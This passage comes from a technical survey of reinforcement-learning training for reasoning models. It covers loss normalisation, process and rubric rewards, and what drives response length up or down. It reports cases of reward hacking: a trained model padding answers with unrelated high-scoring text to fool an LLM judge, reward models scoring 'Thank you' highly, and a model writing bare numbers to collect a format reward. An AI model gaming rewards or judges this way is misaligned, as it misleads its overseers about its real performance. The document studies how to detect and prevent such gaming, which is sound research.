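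A change in answer length does not reliably show whether a new loss divisor has helped. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with different amounts of pressure on length. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the baselines included GRPO's and DAPO's loss rules, accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's rule averaged more than 12,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems and solved 19.5%. With a length penalty that grew stronger on easier problems, it averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7%. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, DAPO's rule without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

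Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that as responses lengthened, the most common answer was correct more often, even when individual responses became less accurate. A growing share of the samples gave some other answer. A loss divisor that lengthens responses could therefore help a system that takes a majority vote but harm one that uses a single response.

All of these comparisons used rewards for whole responses, mostly for a correct result. Liu, Yin and colleagues added a reward for the right format and a penalty near the token limit, and Nohara and colleagues added length penalties in some runs. None varied the loss divisor with step rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to process rewards, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

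### Shared openings as an implicit process reward

Training with outcome rewards alone can still give different credit to different parts of a response. Sullivan and Koller show that this happens whenever several responses in a group begin with the same tokens. Each shared token has the same preceding text in all of those responses, so its gradient is identical in each, and the updates from the different responses add up.

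In one of the paper's examples, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens. These three responses have advantages of +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11, which average −0.22. The update is the same as if a process reward model had given the shared opening the average reward of the three responses that contain it. Training lowers the probability of the opening, even though the best response in the group starts with it.

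The proof assumes that the algorithm uses DAPO's loss, which gives every token the same weight, and makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. GRPO's original loss would also divide each response's weight by its length. If the successful response had 100 tokens and the two failed ones 1,000 each, the weights on the opening would be +0.0155, −0.0011 and −0.0011. The total is positive, so training would make the opening *more* likely. If the successful response were long and the failed ones short, the total would be strongly negative.

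Shared openings are common. When Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems, they found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. A group counted even if its responses shared only a few tokens, but the shared parts grew during training.

This implicit process reward doesn't have the length bias of summed step rewards, because each token gets the average outcome of the responses that share it, and the algorithm doesn't add up these averages over the rest of the response. These averages contain no information beyond the outcomes, so an implicit reward can't identify a faulty step unless the sampled responses happen to branch there.

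Sullivan and Koller consider it a flaw that shared tokens are counted once for every response that contains them. In the example, three responses contain the opening, so its total weight is −0.66. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of responses that share the text up to that token, which reduces the opening's total weight to −0.22. The opening still becomes less likely, but by less. An ordinary estimate of expected reward must count an opening three times if the model writes it three times, so λ-GRPO departs from that estimate to protect exploration.

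In a toy test, GPT-2-small chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1.0, paths that shared its first one or two moves earned a negative reward, and all other paths earned 0.7. Across six settings, the model late in training followed the best path in 0% to 40% of attempts with GRPO and 36% to 75% with λ-GRPO.

With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the Qwen-based model averaged 55.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. A small Llama model improved in one of two comparisons and got slightly worse in the other. These runs used only outcome rewards, and the results compare accuracy, so they don't show whether the correction affects response length.

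### Averaging over turns instead of trajectories

Length can also affect training through the group mean, if an algorithm counts each step of a response separately. This matters for agents, which work in a sequence of turns called a trajectory. In each turn, the model takes an action and receives its result. A trajectory with eight turns then counts four times as much toward the mean as one with two turns.

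*ProCredit* (2026) uses a mean of this kind. It takes the return from each turn and subtracts the average return over all turns of all trajectories for the same task. Suppose one trajectory succeeds in two turns, with a return of 1 at each, and another fails after eight, with a return of 0 at each.

| Reference value | Each successful turn | Each failed turn | Successful total | Failed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
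| Mean over trajectories, 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| Mean over turns, 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1.6 | −1.6 |

When the mean is taken over turns, the advantages of all turns add up to zero. If the turns are equally long, this also removes the imbalance that Huang and colleagues describe for DAPO's rule, without a separate average for each sign.

The two trajectories may have had quite different histories by their second turn, so it isn't obvious that their turns should share a reference value. *ProCredit* justifies this with the usual condition that a baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated. The model's actions in one trajectory don't affect the others, so the average return over the others' turns can serve as a baseline for each of its turns. The condition holds exactly only if the average leaves out the trajectory's own turns. *ProCredit*'s average includes them, so a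 longer trajectory pulls it further towards its own returns, but this effect shrinks as the group grows.

An algorithm could instead compare only turns that have reached the same stage of a task. According to *ProCredit*, such turns may still face different decisions, and an average over only a few of them varies more.

Averaging over turns is riskier if the algorithm subtracts the mean before it sums the rewards. *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn social interaction, analyses process-reward GRPO with each turn as a step and a discount for later turns. It proves that the expected update approaches the direction of the ordinary policy gradient as the group size G grows, with an error proportional to 1/G.

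The proof assumes every trajectory has the same number of turns, so the total subtracted depends only on the turn's position, which is allowed for a baseline. If the model could end the conversation early, the penalty for each remaining step would reappear, and a larger group wouldn't remove it. *ProCredit* avoids this penalty by subtracting the mean only once from each turn's return. It also uses DAPO's loss rule in both of its main settings, which allow up to 50 and 30 turns, so they don't show how its turn-level credit would behave with a loss divided by response length.

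## When responses lengthen, or shorten without step rewards

Scoring a model's reasoning steps can lengthen its responses instead of shortening them. In one run, they grew to thousands of tokens of filler. Responses can also shrink to about ten tokens when no steps are scored.

### A rubric that led to 6,500-token responses

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge. The judge read the problem, a reference solution and the whole response. It gave 1 for a completely correct solution, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one that had fatal errors or didn't address the problem.

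Tan and colleagues call this a process reward because the rubric assesses the reasoning. But each response gets a single score rather than one per step, so summing step rewards can't explain any change in length.

When the rubric score was the only reward in GRPO, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, rose to 44.0% in the first 300 training steps. Over the next 300 steps, responses grew sharply and accuracy started to fall. Accuracy then dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the training reward climbed to its maximum of 1. Responses reached about 6,500 tokens; the limit was 8,192.

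One test problem was to find every positive integer n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. The only answer is 1. In all three attempts, the trained model worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved t − 2 = 0 and gave the answer 2. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to insert high-scoring text when it couldn't solve a problem. But before training, the model had solved this problem in all three attempts, using 866 tokens on average. The models trained in *ScalePRM* did something similar, adding a second problem with its correct solution.

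Tan and colleagues blame the judge's preference for responses that look thorough, but their own check finds little sign of this preference in ordinary text. Three people used the judge's rubric to score 500 responses from the untrained model, without seeing the judge's scores. The table covers the 332 responses with a correct answer.

| Responses | Average tokens | Judge's mean score | People's mean score |
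|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 408 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Middle half | 712 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Longest quarter | 1,508 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 94.6% of these responses. Its overall agreement was 91.2%, which implies about 85% agreement on responses with wrong answers. These figures don't rule out a bias towards length in the much longer and stranger text that the model wrote late in training. PURE's reward model gave high scores to "Thank you" even though it had earlier done well on ordinary solutions.

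### Scoring only correct responses

The simplest fix is to multiply the rubric score by the outcome reward, so that a wrong response always gets 0. With this change, responses grew to no more than about 1,700 tokens and accuracy didn't collapse. But accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% from outcome rewards alone.

PAPO, short for Process-Aware Policy Optimization, keeps the two rewards apart until each has become an advantage. If R is the outcome reward and q the rubric score, the advantage of a correct response is

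A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R) + (q − mean of q) / (standard deviation of q).

The first mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the responses in the group, and the second mean and standard deviation over only the correct ones. A wrong response gets only the first term. If the group has fewer than two correct responses, the second term is zero for every response.

Suppose a group has four correct responses and four wrong ones, and the judge mistakenly accepts two of the wrong ones.

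| Two responses of each kind | Rubric score | Advantage, rubric only | Advantage, outcome × rubric | Advantage, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 1 | +0.90 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Correct, with omissions | 0.5 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, accepted by the judge | 1 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected by the judge | 0 | −1.51 | −0.90 | −1 |

Training with the rubric alone favours a wrong response that fools the judge over a correct response with a gap. Both of the other methods remove that incentive.

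PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, and its responses still grew to about 4,600 tokens. They were more than two-thirds as long as the failed run's responses, and PAPO's accuracy was about twenty times higher. Some of the extra text seems to have been checking. On problems solved by both PAPO and the model trained on outcomes alone, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit verification, compared with 22.7% of the other model's.

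The rubric may also have encouraged length, since it deducts points for omitted details. When all eight responses are correct and one loses half a point for an omission, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then makes that response less likely even though its answer is right, and the model can avoid the penalty by including more detail.

In a further run, Tan and colleagues standardised the rubric scores over the whole group, with wrong responses still fixed at 0, and reached 49.6% accuracy. Most of the gain over 46.3% therefore came from standardising the two rewards separately. Restricting the rubric standardisation to correct responses added another 1.7 points. No run standardised the rewards separately while giving wrong responses the judge's actual score, so it remains unclear whether separate standardisation alone would have stopped the run-on.

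Tan and colleagues also tried replacing the rubric score with the response's length or with random numbers. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench for these runs and for matched runs of the main methods.

| Second reward | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric, correct responses only (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Length, correct responses only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
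| Length, all responses | 43.1% | 1.7% |
| Random, three levels, correct responses only | 42.4% | 37.4% |

Rewarding length in every response destroyed accuracy as thoroughly as the rubric had, while rewarding it only in correct responses helped for a while and then did moderate harm. An exploitable reward does much less damage if the model receives it only for correct answers.

### Reward models that favour longer steps

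A PRM that scores single steps can also favour length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the steps of existing solutions without changing their content, either by writing each step twice or by having a DeepSeek language model reword it at greater length. The PRM tended to give the longer versions higher scores.

They then tested how this affects the choice among finished solutions. For each problem, they used the PRM to choose from sixteen candidates, eight original and eight lengthened, judging each by its lowest step score. The figures below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions to MATH problems.

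| Scoring | Accuracy | Average length chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 44.8% | 555.7 |
| Ordinary PRM with a length penalty | 44.8% | 495.1 |
| Full correction | 49.2% | 313.2 |

The full correction trains the PRM together with a second network that learns the part of the score that correlates with length, and it also subtracts a penalty. A lengthened solution has the same answer as its original, so swapping one for the other can't change accuracy. The 4.4-point gain must therefore come from choosing solutions with different answers, which means the bias had led the PRM to score some wrong solutions above right ones. The penalty alone made the chosen solutions shorter but no more accurate.

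This PRM was trained on PRM800K, the same human labels that PURE used. A preference for longer steps is hard to reconcile with high scores for "Thank you." or a blank line, unless the preference holds only among steps that attempt some mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested versions of ordinary steps, whereas the near-empty responses were unlike anything in the training data. A PRM could therefore lead a model to write longer steps early in training and still give a high score to an empty response if the model happens to produce one.

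The bias favours longer steps rather than more steps, so it needn't produce the step inflation seen in *ScalePRM*. It could still lengthen responses under PURE's min-form rule, which doesn't reward extra steps, because a wordier version of the worst step might score higher. This is a prediction, since Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these scores.

### Plausible reasoning with the wrong answer

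In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for bad incentives in existing data. The VersaPRM dataset has about 84,000 responses to 5,750 exam questions, and each line of reasoning is labelled +1 or −1. They added the labels in each response to its reward for a correct answer, then found the highest total for each question.

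The answer was correct in 52.2% of responses. Only 7.4% of responses had both a correct answer and the highest total, while 3.2% had a wrong answer and the highest total. About three in ten of the responses with the highest total were therefore wrong.

In Forbes and colleagues' formulas, a correct answer and a good line of reasoning each earn 1. A response with ten good lines and the wrong answer therefore scores 10, while one with six good lines and the right answer scores 7. Giving the line labels less weight would make such reversals less common. Forbes and colleagues describe an incentive towards particularly long, plausible reasoning. The arithmetic is consistent with that, but they report no response lengths and trained no model.

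One of the two remedies subtracts a response's own average label from the label of each line. The adjusted labels add up to zero, so they can't change which response has the highest total. Both remedies removed every reversal in the dataset. PURE's failed baseline, by contrast, subtracted an average from other responses, which left a penalty for each extra step.

Subtracting the average label from each line's label is safe only if every token is credited with the whole total. Suppose a response opens with a bad line, labelled −1, and every good line is labelled +1. If one good line follows, the average is 0 and the return-to-go at the second line is 1. If three follow, the average is 0.5, so each good line's adjusted label is also 0.5 and the return-to-go is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The adjusted labels total zero in both cases, but an algorithm that uses the return-to-go would reward the model for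 writing more from the second line on. This is because the return-to-go at that line leaves out the first line's adjusted label, whose fall from −1 to −1.5 would cancel the gain.

### Ten-token responses from format rewards

Models can also stop writing their reasoning when only whole responses earn rewards. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer with GRPO. On GSM8K word problems, with a limit of 200 tokens per response, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, failed both by writing too much and by writing too little.

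The standard run rewarded correct answers, responses that contained an integer, and the use of certain tags. Responses shrank drastically, some to about ten tokens, and the model moved towards writing only digits. The integer reward rose sharply as length fell, and correctness declined. A bare number earns the full integer reward, so the model could collect it without solving the problem, much as the PURE models got a high step score for a polite phrase. GRPO's division by reward spread also gives the format rewards full weight on problems the model never solves.

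Another run added a reward based on response length. The model soon wrote up to the 200-token limit on every problem, and none of its rewards improved. Many ordinary solutions in the other experiments are longer than 200 tokens, so knowing that responses reached the limit means little without knowing what the limit was.

Le and colleagues also trained the 0.5B model on 2,000 harder problems. They dropped the integer reward, because the answers weren't always integers, and added one for clearly laid-out reasoning. Response length then didn't collapse under the standard method. This suggests the integer reward caused the short responses, though the problems and the number of passes over them had changed too.

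Le and colleagues prevented both failures with a denser reward. Their own method, Memory-R⁺, compares each response with stored ones and rewards it for resembling past successes and differing from past failures, so a wrong response gets some credit for being close to a good one. They saw no collapse in any run with it, although a version that rewarded only resemblance to successes sometimes produced overlong responses. A dense reward can therefore stabilise length if the easiest way to earn it is to write something that resembles a real solution.

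Final scores can hide these failures. After the standard GSM8K runs, the 0.5B model averaged 27.5% on that benchmark, close to its 27.8% before training. But the standard deviation over three runs was 6.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the runs with the length-based reward.

### A rubric balanced by a length penalty

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, combined a reward that favours long reasoning with one that favours short reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, on about 40,000 questions about audio clips. Each response earned

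reward for answer and format + γ × rubric score + δ × (1 − length/L),

where γ and δ are weights and L is a reference length.

Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the criteria for each question and judged whether a response met them. One criterion is whether the reasoning rests on what can be heard in the clip. As training went on, Gemini compared the model's latest responses and added criteria that separated the better responses from the worse.

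Yu and colleagues expected the rubric to lengthen responses, because a longer response can satisfy more criteria. The penalty sets a price on this. If meeting a criterion of weight w takes k extra tokens, the total reward rises only when

k < γwL/δ.

With equal weights γ and δ, a reference length of 1,000 tokens and a criterion worth 0.2, the model gains reward by using up to 200 tokens to meet the criterion.

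They report that reasoning settled at a stable length, without collapsing or growing indefinitely. The rubric and the penalty push length in opposite directions, so this result doesn't show that a process reward alone would keep reasoning from vanishing. Without either, the reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a model that guesses the right option gets the same reward as one that bases its answer on the clip, provided it fills in the required tags.

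The method also discards any criterion that all responses in a group meet or all fail. If no criterion is left and all the answers are equally good, the rewards differ only in the length penalty. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the penalty's weight δ. New criteria may make such groups rare.

### Shortening caused by the token limit

A limit on response length can shorten responses even without a length penalty or process reward. A response that reaches the limit before giving a final answer gets an outcome reward of 0, because the checker has no answer to mark.

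Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 50% of the time with 1,500. The longer approach has the higher expected reward under a limit of 4,096 tokens, but it gets no reward under a limit of 2,048, so training with the lower limit moves the model towards the shorter, less accurate approach. Accuracy measured under that limit still goes up, because more responses finish. The loss of accuracy would appear only in a test with a higher limit.

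The end-of-sequence token adds to this effect. A response cut off by the limit doesn't contain that token, so penalising the response lowers the probability of tokens that continue the text and makes stopping more likely. Penalising a failed response that ends normally makes stopping less likely, because that response does contain the token. GRPO's loss normalisation weakens the pressure to stop, since responses cut off by the limit are the longest.

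Some training methods penalise long responses even before they reach the length limit. Tan and colleagues used DAPO for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a penalty that covers the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 8,192. Responses in such a run could shorten because of the penalty, whatever effect the step rewards have.

### Measurements that separate the causes

A curve of average response length is not enough to distinguish these cases. Six measurements would distinguish most of them, and a training run already produces the text they require.

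| Measurement | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Length of correct and incorrect responses, taken separately | A change in how the model writes from a change in how often it is right |
| Step count, next to token count | Less text from merged steps, and more steps from longer ones |
| Length of the final answer, and the share of responses that have one | Lost reasoning from a lost answer |
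| Truncation rate | Pressure from the token limit from pressure by the reward |
| Mean step reward | A sum that favours more steps from one that favours fewer |
| Accuracy at matched length | Harm done by the change in length from worse reasoning at every length |

The first measurement matters because wrong responses are often longer than right ones. If correct responses average 500 tokens and incorrect ones 1,000, a model that is right 40% of the time averages 800 tokens. Raising its accuracy to 70% lowers the average to 650, even if correct and incorrect responses each stay the same length on average.

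Step and token counts can move in opposite directions, as in the PURE runs where the whole response became one long step. The final answer needs its own count because a response can lose its reasoning or its answer independently. Le and colleagues' model stopped reasoning but still gave a number, while one of PURE's models wrote seven paragraphs of planning and never gave an answer.

The truncation rate is most useful alongside the share of responses without a final answer. If both fall as responses get shorter, and accuracy doesn't drop under a higher length limit, the model has probably learned to finish in time. A high truncation rate makes average length unreliable, because the responses that were cut off would have been longer by an unknown amount.

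The mean step reward should be calculated from the values that enter the sum, after any centring or weighting. A positive mean suggests that padding raises the total reward, while a negative mean suggests that stopping early does. Calculating the mean at each position in the response is better, since a few high-scoring opening steps can hide later losses. If a rubric gives one score to the whole response, that score should be tracked alongside accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' failed run, the score rose to 1 while accuracy fell to almost zero.

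Comparing accuracy among responses of similar length, before and after training, shows whether a change in length explains a change in accuracy. Suppose short responses are right 40% of the time and long ones 70%, and training raises the share of short responses from 30% to 80%. Overall accuracy falls from 61% to 46% with no change at either length, so the shift in length accounts for the whole loss. If accuracy has also fallen among the long responses, something else has contributed to the loss. The comparison must be within each problem because models tend to write more on hard problems, which alone can make long responses look inaccurate. SPRO's responses were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's and its accuracy was higher, but we would need a similar comparison to tell whether the shorter text itself helped.
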